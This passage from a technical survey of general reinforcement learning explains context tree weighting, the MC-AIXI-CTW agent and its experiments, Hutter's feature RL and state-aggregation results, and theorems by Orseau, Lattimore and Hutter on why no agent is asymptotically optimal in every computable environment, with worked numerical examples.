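A mixture is normally slow to use, because every new percept requires an update for every environment in the class. Context tree weighting avoids this for models called prediction suffix trees. Each tree is a rule for how much of the recent past matters. One tree might look only at the last bit if that bit is 1, but at the last two bits if it is 0. This gives three contexts (1, 10 and 00), and each has its own probability that the next bit is 1. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed a context so far, the estimate of that probability is

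$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

A tree's prior weight is $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is the number of bits needed to describe its shape. As in AIXI, simpler models start with more weight.

There are 26 trees with a depth of at most 3, and about 210 billion with a depth of at most 6. Context tree weighting sums over all of them without listing them. For each context $c$, it stores a weighted probability $P_c$ of the bits that have followed $c$:

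$$P_c = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_c + \tfrac12\,P_{0c}\,P_{1c}$$

Here $\mathrm{KT}_c$ is the probability that the counting rule gives to those bits, and $0c$ and $1c$ are the two contexts that reach one bit further back. The first term covers trees that stop at $c$, and the second covers trees that branch further there. At the maximum depth $D$, only $\mathrm{KT}_c$ remains. Expanding the formula fully gives one term for each tree, multiplied by its prior weight. A new bit affects only one context of each length, so an update takes $D+1$ small calculations.

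Suppose the maximum depth is 1 and the bits so far are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, where the first bit serves only as context. There are two trees, each with prior weight 1/2. The tree without memory gives the other four bits a probability of 3/128. The tree with one bit of memory gives them $\tfrac38 \cdot \tfrac38 = \tfrac{9}{64}$, six times as much, because both bits that followed a 0 were 1 and both bits that followed a 1 were 0. Its weight rises to 6/7. The probability that the next bit is 1 is 5/6 under this tree, 1/2 under the tree without memory, and 11/14, or about 79%, under the mixture.

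To model an environment this way, Veness and colleagues encode actions and percepts as bits. The trees use the actions as part of the context but do not predict them. For the lock that rewards left, right, left, one bit can encode each press and one bit each reward. Five bits of context are then enough to predict the next reward: the current press, the two presses before it, and the two rewards in between.

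The method learns any environment in which the next percept depends, by a fixed rule, on a fixed number of recent steps, provided the contexts are long enough. The total expected squared error over $n$ steps then grows only like $\log n$.

### Sampling futures instead of searching them all

Full expectimax is too slow even for one of the small test problems, a maze with 4 actions and 16 possible observations. A search 8 steps ahead would have to cover $64^8$ sequences of actions and observations, about 280 trillion. MC-AIXI-CTW instead sampled 500 futures per step during training.

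It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that had already worked well in computer Go. Each simulated future goes through four stages:

1. Starting from the real history, the program picks actions by the rule below and draws percepts from the mixture, until it reaches a history that is not yet in its search tree.
2. It adds that history to the tree.
3. It continues with random actions up to the horizon.
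4. It updates the average reward of every history and action along the path.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $m$ steps still to go, the rule in stage 1 picks the action with the highest

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

where $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward so far from taking $a$ after $h$, $T$ counts visits, and $C$ controls how widely the search spreads. (The program first tries every action once.) Suppose $C = 1$ and one action has a scaled average of 0.6 after 90 tries, while another has 0.4 after 10. Their scores are 0.83 and 1.08, so the search tries the second action next. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the exact expectimax values for that horizon.

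The program also updates the context trees with the simulated percepts, then reverses these updates after each simulation. The search can therefore take into account what the agent would learn from an action. In principle, it explores whenever the information is worth more than the reward given up to get it, as AIXI does. In the tests, however, it looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, and the benefits of exploring often come later than that. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent act at random some of the time, less often as it gained experience. In the Pac-Man test, the chance of a random action started near 100% and was still 37% after 100,000 steps.

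At each step, the agent searches, takes the best action or a random one, receives a percept and updates its trees. The time per step does not grow with the length of the history.

### The experiments

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks without telling it the rules. In most of them, the agent cannot observe some important information. In Tiger, for example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. Listening gives −1 and reports the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After one report, opening the door that seems safe gives −6.5 on average. After two reports that agree, it gives about 6.7 on average, so the agent has to remember what it has heard.

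After training, the researchers switched off the random actions and measured the average reward over 5,000 steps. The table shows the resources that gave near-optimal play in the eight smaller tasks, with rewards on each task's own scale. The last column gives the score with a simpler planner, which tries each first action equally often and then acts at random.

| Task | Training steps | Simulations per step | Seconds per step | Average reward | Simpler planner |
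|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
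| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

On most of these tasks the simpler planner did about as well, so learning a good model mattered more than searching deeply. The clear exception is Extended Tiger, where the agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while sitting, and has to stand up before it can open a door. The simpler planner scored close to −1 per step there, which is what an agent gets by listening at every step.

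Rock-paper-scissors also rewards planning. The opponent plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with rock. The best reply to random play is scissors, which has an average reward of zero but loses to rock a third of the time. After each such loss, paper is certain to win the next round. These certain wins make up a quarter of all rounds and the other rounds average zero, which gives the average reward of 0.25 per round that the agent achieved.

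The researchers compared MC-AIXI-CTW with U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum developed in the 1990s, splits a state in two when the histories in it lead to statistically different rewards. Active-LZ builds its model with the Lempel–Ziv compression scheme. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every task where they were compared. Active-LZ could not run on tic-tac-toe in reasonable time, because it lists every possible percept at each step. U-Tree could take up to two days to run 50,000 training steps. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues report that an earlier version of their agent played rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million rounds, while the published results for Active-LZ were still below the optimum after 100 million.

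The ninth task was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ underlying states. The agent did not know the maze. At each step it received 16 bits encoding adjacent walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. Its score rose with both experience and search time. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. This may be partly because each step takes 26 bits to record, so its 96 bits of context covered fewer than four steps. The best possible score is unknown, so it is unclear how far the agent fell short.

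### What the smaller class leaves out

Every model in the class has bounded memory. AIXI's class also includes the earlier environment that rewards the agent at step $2k$ for repeating the bit from step $k$. With three bits per step, 96 bits of context cover 32 steps, so from about step 64 the context no longer includes the relevant bit. Even before that, no fixed tree fits the environment, because the delay keeps growing.

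Even with a bounded memory, the agent needs a prohibitive amount of experience if accurate prediction requires a large tree, because it learns the counts for each context separately. Veness and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels in up to 128 colours, so a 96-bit memory holds fewer than 14 pixels.

The theory behind the agent is also weaker than AIXI's. If the environment has a fixed memory length and no traps, Hutter's self-optimising theorem suggests that the average reward approaches the optimum over a long enough life. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for this is not fully rigorous, because the theorem requires a countable class of environments, while the counting rule amounts to a mixture over the uncountable set of probabilities between 0 and 1. The agent's short horizon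 and random exploration also depart from the Bayes-optimal policy.

Neural networks soon handled input that this agent could not. In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network, whose creators included Veness and his co-author David Silver, learned 49 Atari games from screen images and played them at a level comparable to a professional games tester. Its neural network estimated the value of each action without averaging over environments or searching ahead. Unlike a context tree, it could treat similar screens alike. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues used a method related to context trees to estimate how unfamiliar a screen was, and gave a deep Q-network extra reward for reaching unfamiliar ones.

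### Choosing a state by compression

The other route is to turn the problem into a small MDP. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009), Hutter proposed an agent that searches for a map $\Phi$ from histories to a small set of states, $s_t = \Phi(h_t)$. The agent estimates the resulting MDP from counts and solves it. To encourage exploration, it adds, for each state and action, one imaginary transition to a state with very high reward. The estimated probability of that transition shrinks as the real counts grow.

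The hard part is choosing $\Phi$. If there are too few states, histories that require different actions end up together. With too many, the agent rarely sees the same state twice. Hutter's criterion is how well the map compresses the agent's experience:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(\Phi \mid h) = \mathrm{CL}(s_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) + \mathrm{CL}(r_{1:n} \mid s_{1:n}, a_{1:n}) + \mathrm{CL}(\Phi)$$

$\mathrm{CL}$ stands for code length in bits. The first term is the cost of recording the states, given the actions. The second is the cost of recording the rewards once the states are known, and the third penalises complicated maps. To record $n$ symbols from an alphabet of size $k$, one needs about

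$$nH + \frac{k-1}{2}\log_2 n$$

bits. The entropy $H$ is the average number of bits per symbol when the frequencies are known. The second part pays for recording the frequencies themselves, to a precision of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, because $n$ samples do not justify more.

Hutter illustrates this with an environment that has only one action. It shows a random bit at every step, and the reward is twice the previous bit plus the current one. Two bits of memory are therefore exactly enough. The costs of remembering the last $k$ bits, without the penalty for the map itself, are:

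| Bits remembered | Cost | After 20 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2n + \tfrac32\log_2 n$ | 46 | 2,015 |
| 1 | $2n + 4\log_2 (n/2)$ | 53 | 2,036 |
| 2 | $n + 12\log_2 (n/4)$ | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | $n + 40\log_2 (n/8)$ | 73 | 1,279 |

After 20 steps, the criterion still selects a map with no memory because there is too little data to justify four states, but after 1,000 steps it clearly selects the right map.

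### Why the cost function was hard to get right

Hutter's short conference paper *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) left open whether minimising this cost was the right criterion. A simple case shows why one might doubt it. Suppose that at each step a lamp shows red or green at random, and the agent then presses one of two buttons. The button that matches the lamp gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4. An agent that always presses the matching button averages 0.6 per step, while one that ignores the lamp averages 0.5.

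Recording the lamp's colour takes one bit per step. Knowing the colour shortens the reward code only from 1 bit to 0.97, so the useful map needs 1.97 bits per step, while the map that ignores the lamp needs 1. The criterion therefore selects the worse map, however much data the agent collects. Any unpredictable part of the state adds its full code length to the total, even when the agent needs that information to choose well.

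*Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) changed the balance by giving the state code a weight of $\alpha$ and the reward code $1-\alpha$. In the lamp example, the useful map is selected if $\alpha$ is below about 0.028. The right weight therefore depends on the environment, which the agent does not know. The weights matter at every data length in this example, although Nguyen and colleagues write that they can be ignored with a very large amount of data. Setting $\alpha$ to zero does not work either, because a map that uses the latest reward as the state needs no bits to encode the rewards, even though such a state may not help in choosing an action.

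They also reduced the penalty for recording frequencies by a second factor $\beta$. With limited data, this penalty can outweigh the benefit of a good map, as it did after 20 steps in Hutter's example. But the penalty is meant to stop the agent from fitting states to noise.

Searching for the map is also hard, because Nguyen and colleagues again used context trees, and the number of trees grows doubly exponentially with depth. Their agent starts with random actions, searches for a tree with low cost by making random changes, and runs Q-learning on the resulting states. It then repeats the search with the longer history. Across four test problems it outperformed U-Tree and Active-LZ and was competitive with MC-AIXI-CTW while using less time and memory. However, it relies on a single tree, so it can act on the wrong summary of the history, whereas the mixture in MC-AIXI-CTW would still give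 weight to alternatives.

### Sharing states when the result is not Markov

The 2009 cost function favours maps whose states form an MDP. In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014), Hutter proved that this is much more than an agent needs. Let $Q^*(h,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ and acting optimally from then on, with geometric discounting. The theorem has one condition on the map. For every action, any two histories $h$ and $\tilde h$ that share a state must have nearly the same optimal value:

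$$|Q^*(h,a) - Q^*(\tilde h,a)| \leq \varepsilon$$

One then builds a small MDP by averaging over the histories in each state, with any weights. If the agent follows the optimal policy of this MDP in the real environment, the value it loses is at most

$$V^*(h) - V^{\tilde\pi}(h) \;\leq\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The real sequence of states need not be Markov, even approximately, and its rules may change over time.

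The proof compares the optimal values in the small MDP with the true ones. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between them. After one step, the remaining values differ by at most $\delta$, which discounting reduces to $\gamma\delta$. Averaging over histories in the same state adds at most $\varepsilon$. Therefore $\delta \leq \gamma\delta + \varepsilon$, which gives $\delta \leq \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An action that looks best in the small MDP can be worse than the true best action by up to $2\delta$. The agent may make such an error at every step, which multiplies the bound by the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

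Hutter gives an example in which four observations merge into two states, A and B. There is nothing to choose, so only the values matter. With $\gamma = 1/2$ it looks like this:

| Observation | Merged state | Reward | Next merged state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | A | 1/6 | A or B, equally likely | 1/3 |
| 10 | A | 0 | always B | 1/3 |
| 01 | B | 5/6 | A or B, equally likely | 2/3 |
| 11 | B | 1 | always A | 2/3 |

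The merged process is not Markov, because what follows A depends on which observation A stands for, but observations merged into the same state have the same value. If we average the first two rows equally, A has a reward of 1/12 and leads to B with probability 3/4. Its value in the small MDP is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{12} + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac13 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac23\right) = \tfrac13$, which is exactly correct. Any other weights give the same answer.

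The reduction in states can be far greater. No finite MDP or POMDP describes the environment that rewards the agent at step $2k$ for repeating the bit from step $k$, but its optimal values take only three forms: the agent should now answer 0, it should now answer 1, or its action does not matter. An MDP with three states is therefore enough, with $\varepsilon = 0$, though the agent still has to remember an ever longer list of bits to map its history to one of these states.

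### How weak the condition can be

Merging histories into one state can lead to the wrong action even when those histories share the same best action. In Hutter's counterexample, the agent cares only about the next reward and can be in one of two situations. Action α gives a reward of 1/6 in the first situation and 1 in the second, and always leads to the first. Action β gives 0 and 1/2, and leads to either situation with equal probability. So α is better in both. Suppose a model merges the two situations and rates each action by its average reward when the agent always takes it. Always choosing α keeps the agent in the first situation, for an average of 1/6, while always choosing β gives an average of 1/4. The merged model therefore recommends β, even though α is better in both situations.

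The problem is that the optimal values of the two situations, 1/6 and 1, are far apart. Hutter proved that the small MDP gives the right policy if histories in the same state have the same best action and exactly the same optimal value, even if the values of their other actions differ. He left open whether this holds approximately when the optimal values are only nearly equal.

The difference matters for the number of states. Under the proved theorem, one can divide the possible values of each action into small intervals and give every combination of intervals its own state. For a maximum loss of $\varepsilon'$, with values between 0 and 1, this requires at most

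$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^2}\right)^{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

states, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The bound is the same for every environment, however complicated. It is also enormous. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a loss of 0.1, it is 9 million, and with four actions it is about 80 trillion. If the open version held, the number would grow only in proportion to the number of actions. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020) returns to this aggregation method for problems with many actions.

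### Finding such a map

The map behind this bound groups histories by their optimal values, and an agent that already knew those values would not need the MDP. Hutter points out that the result becomes useful only if an agent can search a rich class of maps that contains a good one. Such an agent no longer has to reject a map merely because its states are not Markov.

Given a map, the agent can estimate the small MDP by counting. Hutter's proof of this assumes that every relevant action in every state recurs at a positive rate and that the averages behave regularly. The aggregation theorem itself allows traps, but an agent in a trap may never return to the states it still needs to learn about.

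Judging the map is harder, because the small MDP always has a consistent solution, even when the map is useless. Suppose an agent presses the lock's buttons at random and treats every history as the same state. It finds that pressing right never gives a reward and pressing left gives one a quarter of the time. The best policy in the resulting one-state MDP is always to press left, with a predicted reward of 0.25 per step, but in the real lock this policy gets no reward.

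Hutter suggested comparing maps with each other. If splitting a map's states more finely changes the calculated values or the best actions, the coarser map may have lost something important. If neither changes, the agent can keep the coarser map. He worked this out for unlimited data and exact maps. For limited data, he pointed to existing algorithms that choose among candidate maps and have regret bounds between the order of $\sqrt{n}$ and $n^{2/3}$ over $n$ steps. Those bounds assume that at least one candidate produces a true MDP, and they concern average reward, while his theorems concern discounted reward. In 2014, no algorithm yet learned maps beyond MDPs with a guarantee of this kind.

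## 2010 to 2013: Why no agent ends up optimal in every computable environment

No policy is self-optimising for all computable environments, because some start with an irreversible choice between permanently high and permanently low reward. An agent that chose badly might still learn to do as well as possible from then on. In his 2005 book, Hutter conjectured that AIXI does this in every computable environment, at least on average over time. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it does not. A year later, Lattimore and Hutter showed that the problem affects many agents besides AIXI.

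### Two kinds of optimality in the limit

Lattimore and Hutter define a strong and a weak version of the goal. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class,

$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0$$

and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap goes to zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\Big) \;\to\; 0$$

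Here $h_{<t}$ is the history that $\pi$ itself produces in $\mu$, and $V_\mu^*(h_{<t})$ is the best value still available from there.

An example from Leike shows how the two differ. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and an agent pulls the second lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap is at least 0.1 at each of those steps, so it never converges to zero. But the agent pulls the second lever on only 20 of the first million steps, and the average gap does converge to zero.

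Lattimore and Hutter concede that taking an average is somewhat arbitrary and that one could require mistakes to be much rarer. They chose the weakest condition of this kind that still made sense to them, but even that was too strong for some discount functions.

### Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives nothing before some unknown step $k$, but may give a reward of 1 every time from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward, and $\frac{1}{2k(k+1)}$ to each starting step $k$. The discount factor is 0.9, so trying the second action is worthwhile only if it has more than a 1/11 chance of giving a reward, as in the earlier example where a failed try lost one step.

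At step 1 that chance is 1/4, so the agent has good reason to explore early on. Now suppose it tries the second action at step 10 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 10, and the chance that the action will ever give a reward drops to 1/12. No later attempt can be worth the reward the agent would give up to make it, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts to give a reward of 1 per step at step 1,000, the agent still collects only 0.5.

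With other weights, the agent would make its last attempt at a different time, but it would still eventually stop trying. Probabilities spread over infinitely many starting steps must shrink towards zero, so the remaining probability eventually becomes too small to justify another attempt. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives a similar example, in which the Bayes-optimal agent must explore early in life, but once it has explored at step 100 or later, exploring again is never worth the lost reward.

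Orseau's theorem covers every Bayes-optimal agent whose class includes all computable environments, whatever the prior weights. Leike gives a short proof using an environment $\mu$ with two actions, exploit and explore. Exploiting gives a reward of 1/2. Exploring starts a stretch of zero reward, after which the agent returns to where it was. A stretch that begins at step $t$ lasts until at most $1/t$ of the discount weight is left. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is 66 steps at $t = 1{,}000$.

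Suppose the agent explored infinitely often in $\mu$.

1. Whenever it explores at step $t$, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$.
2. The agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the truth, as the section on the first guarantees explained. At those steps, then, the estimate must also approach zero.
3. However, the estimate can never fall below $w_\mu/2$ when the agent is choosing between the two actions. Since $\mu$ is deterministic and never predicts wrongly, its weight never drops below the prior weight $w_\mu$, and exploiting for ever would be worth 1/2 in it.

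The last two points contradict each other, so the agent explores only finitely often. Let $t_0$ be a step after its last exploration has ended. A second environment $\nu$ is identical to $\mu$ before $t_0$, but from then on the exploring action gives reward 1 every time. The agent never takes that action again, so it receives the same percepts in $\nu$ as in $\mu$ and behaves the same way. It receives reward 1/2 per step forever, while the optimum is 1, so the gap stays at 1/2.

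AIXI is therefore not even weakly optimal. Neither environment contains a trap, and in $\nu$ the agent could double its reward at any moment.

Orseau called this the "good enough effect". His later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), nevertheless describes the behaviour as "still the most rational one". This is hard to dispute if the agent's goal is to maximise expected reward. In the example with the unknown starting step, trying the second action again after step 10 would lower the agent's expected reward. Eventually learning the best policy is a different goal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* attributes the conflict between these goals to discounting, which forces an agent to start exploiting before it has explored enough, so the biases of its prior persist.

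### No policy is strongly optimal

Agents of some other design might have escaped Orseau's result. Lattimore and Hutter ruled most of them out with a theorem about the class of deterministic computable environments. The negative results carry over to any larger class, since a policy that succeeded there would also succeed here. For deterministic policies and any computable discount function, the theorem has three parts:

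1. No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
2. No computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. With the discount weights $\gamma_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal.

The proof of the first part uses an environment $\mu$ with two actions, up and down. The reward is always 1/2 for up and 0 for down, so the optimal value is 1/2. Suppose $\pi$ is strongly optimal. A run of consecutive down actions is "long" if it accounts for at least a quarter of the discount weight that remained when it began. With a discount factor of 0.99, this takes 29 actions.

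When $\pi$ begins a long run at step $t$, it earns nothing on at least a quarter of the weight and at most 1/2 on the rest:

$$V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \;\leq\; \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac38$$

That is 1/8 below the optimum. If $\pi$ made long runs infinitely often, the gap would keep returning to at least 1/8. So from some step $T$ onward, $\pi$ never begins another long run.

The altered copy $\nu$ gives the same rewards as $\mu$, with one exception. If the agent makes a long run that began at step $T$ or later, the press that completes the run pays 1, and so does every later press of down. Since $\pi$ never completes such a run, it sees no difference between $\nu$ and $\mu$, and its value from step $T$ onwards is at most 1/2. An agent that instead presses down from step $t \geq T$ onwards earns nothing until the run is long, then 1 for ever. The unpaid presses carry less than a quarter of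 the weight, so

$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) \;\geq\; \tfrac34 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$$

at every step from $T$ on. With a discount factor of 0.99, there are 28 unpaid presses, and pressing down is worth 0.755.

A program for $\nu$ must compute whether a run is long, which it can do if the discount function is computable. The step $T$ is a constant written into the program, so the program exists even though nobody knows how to find $T$. So $\nu$ belongs to the class, and $\pi$ is not strongly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter suspect that strongly optimal policies exist for some incomputable discount functions, but expect those functions to be unrealistic.

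Unlike in the heaven-and-hell example, the agent here can always find out whether a long run is worthwhile. But it has to keep checking because the answer may change, and each check makes it suboptimal again in environments where a long run is still not worthwhile.

### No computable policy is weakly optimal

The second part has a much shorter proof. Let $\pi$ be any computable policy, and consider an environment that runs $\pi$ on the history so far and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from $\pi$'s choice and 0 otherwise. This environment is computable because $\pi$ is. An agent that follows $\pi$ gets 0 at every step, while the optimum is 1, so the gap is always 1. Putnam's argument against computable predictors used the same trick.

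Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with a random number generator could do better, though they thought it unlikely. A small change to the proof seems to settle this, at least if another program can calculate the policy's action probabilities to any accuracy. With two actions, the environment calculates these probabilities and gives a reward of 1 for the less likely action. The policy's average reward is then at most about 1/2 per step, while the optimum is still 1.

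It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The environment in the proof is about as complex as the policy itself, and Lattimore and Hutter point out that the world generally doesn't seem to be designed against us. They see more of a problem if the environment contains another learning agent, since the two could keep growing more complex in response to each other. An agent could also settle for a smaller class of environments. If the class contains just the finite MDPs with deterministic transitions and rational rewards, the exploring policy they construct (described below) can run on a computer with access to random numbers.

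### How a growing horizon rules out even weak optimality

The third part depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)} = \frac1k - \frac{1}{k+1}$, the weights from step $t$ onwards add up to $1/t$. The weights from step $2t$ onwards add up to half of that, so the next $t$ steps always carry half of the weight the agent gives to the future.

At step $t$, a valuable reward can therefore be worth pursuing even if it comes only after another $t$ unrewarding steps. To check for such a reward, the agent has to explore for as long as it has already run, so a check at step one million takes another million steps. Such checks never become a negligible fraction of the agent's total running time.

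The proof again uses up and down, but this time down gives a reward of 1/4, so exploring loses less reward. Suppose $\pi$ presses down at every step from $t$ to $2t$. During the first half of that run, its value is at least 1/16 below the optimum. Those steps make up a quarter of the first $2t$ steps, so the average gap at step $2t$ is at least 1/64. If this happens infinitely often, the average gap cannot go to zero.

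So a weakly optimal policy has to stop making such runs after some step $T$. In the altered copy, a later run of this length unlocks a reward of 1 for every further press of down. Starting such a run gives 1/4 on half of the weight and 1 on the other half, for a value of about

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 = \tfrac58$$

The policy $\pi$ never unlocks the reward, so its value is at most 1/2, and a gap of about 1/8 remains for ever.

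A growing horizon does not cause this problem if it grows more slowly than the agent's age. The table gives the number of steps that carry half of the remaining weight and, in brackets, that number as a share of the agent's age.

| Discount weight $\gamma_t$ | At step 1,000 | At step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.99^t$ | 69 (7%) | 69 (0.007%) |
| $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | about 44 (4%) | about 1,390 (0.1%) |
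| $\frac{1}{t(t+1)}$ | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000,000 (100%) |

Lattimore and Hutter expected the argument to extend to other horizons that grow in proportion to age. Lattimore proved a general condition in the 2013 thesis *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, and Leike restates it. If the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ does not become a vanishing fraction of $t$ for every $\varepsilon$, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments.

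In the self-optimising result for MDPs, a growing horizon helped because it gave the agent time to explore. Without the Markov assumption, the environment can reward a run of actions of any length, so the agent has more to explore the further ahead it looks.

Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure caps the total reward instead of using a discount function. Lattimore and Hutter note that all their negative results still hold in that setting, but their one positive result does not.

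### A policy that succeeds on average

That positive result is for geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter constructed a policy that is weakly optimal, with probability 1, in every deterministic computable environment. Unless it is exploring, the agent acts optimally for the first environment, in a numbered list of them all, that fits its whole history. At step $n$, it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/n$ and chooses its actions by coin toss for $\log n$ steps.

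The proof has to show that the agent ends up with a good enough model and that exploring costs little on average.

The agent changes its model only when the model makes a wrong prediction, and then it moves down the list. It can never move past the true environment, which always fits its observations, so after finitely many changes it keeps one model for good. That model need not be the true environment, but it never makes a wrong prediction again. If the model overestimated the reward from the agent's plan, the agent would find out by following the plan.

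The agent could still fall short if a better plan exists and the model underestimates its value. Suppose this happens on a lasting fraction of all steps. Following the better plan for some number $h$ of steps would then produce a percept that the model predicts wrongly. Under geometric discounting, $h$ does not depend on the agent's age, so eventually every burst is longer than $h$. The sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \ldots$ is infinite, and so is the sum over any lasting fraction of its terms. With probability 1, infinitely many bursts therefore begin at a step where a better plan exists. With two actions, each of these bursts has a chance of about $2^{-h}$ of following that plan by luck. Eventually one does, and the model makes a wrong prediction, which contradicts the assumption that the agent keeps the model for good.

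The bursts also take up very little time. On average, the first million steps contain about 14 bursts, totalling roughly 100 exploring steps.

By the same numbers, the theorem guarantees little within any realistic lifetime. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a better plan's advantage appears only after 22 steps. Bursts reach that length after about 3.6 billion steps, and each then has about a one in four million chance of following the plan. Since the number of bursts grows only logarithmically with the agent's age, four million bursts would take about $e^{4{,}000{,}000}$ steps.

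No program can run this policy, as the second part of the theorem requires. First, no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else, so none can find the first one that fits. Second, the policy tosses coins. Lattimore and Hutter can make it deterministic by replacing the tosses with one fixed sequence that passes every computable test of randomness, but no program can generate such a sequence.

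If the list orders environments from simple to complex, this agent probably resembles AIXI in most respects, except that it never stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter believed that AIXI would also become weakly optimal if it explored similarly, and Lattimore later proved a similar result for a Bayesian agent in his thesis.

### Policies that toss coins

Leike stresses that the first and third parts of the theorem hold only for deterministic policies. The proof of the first part needs a step $T$ after which the policy never starts another long run, and a randomised policy may not have one. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) explain that this is because a randomised policy can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring shrinks to zero. For example, it can explore with probability $1/t$ at step $t$.

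In the up-and-down environments, a long run is 29 presses when the discount factor is 0.99. Suppose an agent presses down at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/29}$, and always presses down once it has received a reward of 1. In the original environment, the expected loss per step is half of that probability, so the gap goes to zero. The chance that the next 29 presses are all down is about $1/t$. The sum of these chances is infinite even over runs that do not overlap, so with probability 1 the agent keeps making long runs forever. If a long run unlocks a reward, the agent eventually finds it, whatever the value of $T$.

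This agent is therefore strongly optimal in the original environment and in all its altered copies. But its chance of pressing down doesn't fall to 1% until step $10^{58}$. Researchers later found randomised agents that are strongly optimal in every computable environment, provided the horizon stays bounded.

Lattimore and Hutter's own exploring policy does not have this property, even with real coin tosses. It commits to a whole burst of exploration at a time, so the gap can reopen whenever a burst begins.

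### A trapped agent counts as optimal

Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its current history, so, as with $\gamma$-regret, an agent that has ruined its prospects has no gap. In the heaven-and-hell pair, every policy is strongly optimal in both environments, even one that leads to hell and gets reward 0 for ever, because no action after the first step affects the reward.

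Lattimore and Hutter raised this objection themselves. They say the problem seems unavoidable when learning in environments with traps, and that it also affects the usual guarantees for learning in arbitrary finite MDPs. No agent could meet a criterion that penalised it for falling into a trap, just as no agent can be self-optimising in every computable environment.

Still, the criterion gives an agent no reason to be careful, even when it has evidence of danger. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* points out that an agent can become weakly optimal by deliberately entering a trap, since the best policy inside it may be very simple.

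## 2015: How the prior can decide what AIXI does

Orseau's theorem holds for every universal prior, but it needs a specially built environment, and AIXI may explore for a long time before it stops. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter instead designed the prior and left the environment open. With a suitable universal prior, AIXI copies almost any chosen behaviour from its first step, and experience never corrects it.

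A prior counts as universal if it gives every environment in the class positive weight, which is a weak demand. Take any universal mixture $\xi$, any environment $\rho$ in the class and a small number $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\xi' = (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho + \varepsilon\,\xi$$

is also a universal mixture, because every environment keeps at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its old weight. A designer can therefore put 99% of the weight on a single environment.

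### The indifference prior: scrambled controls

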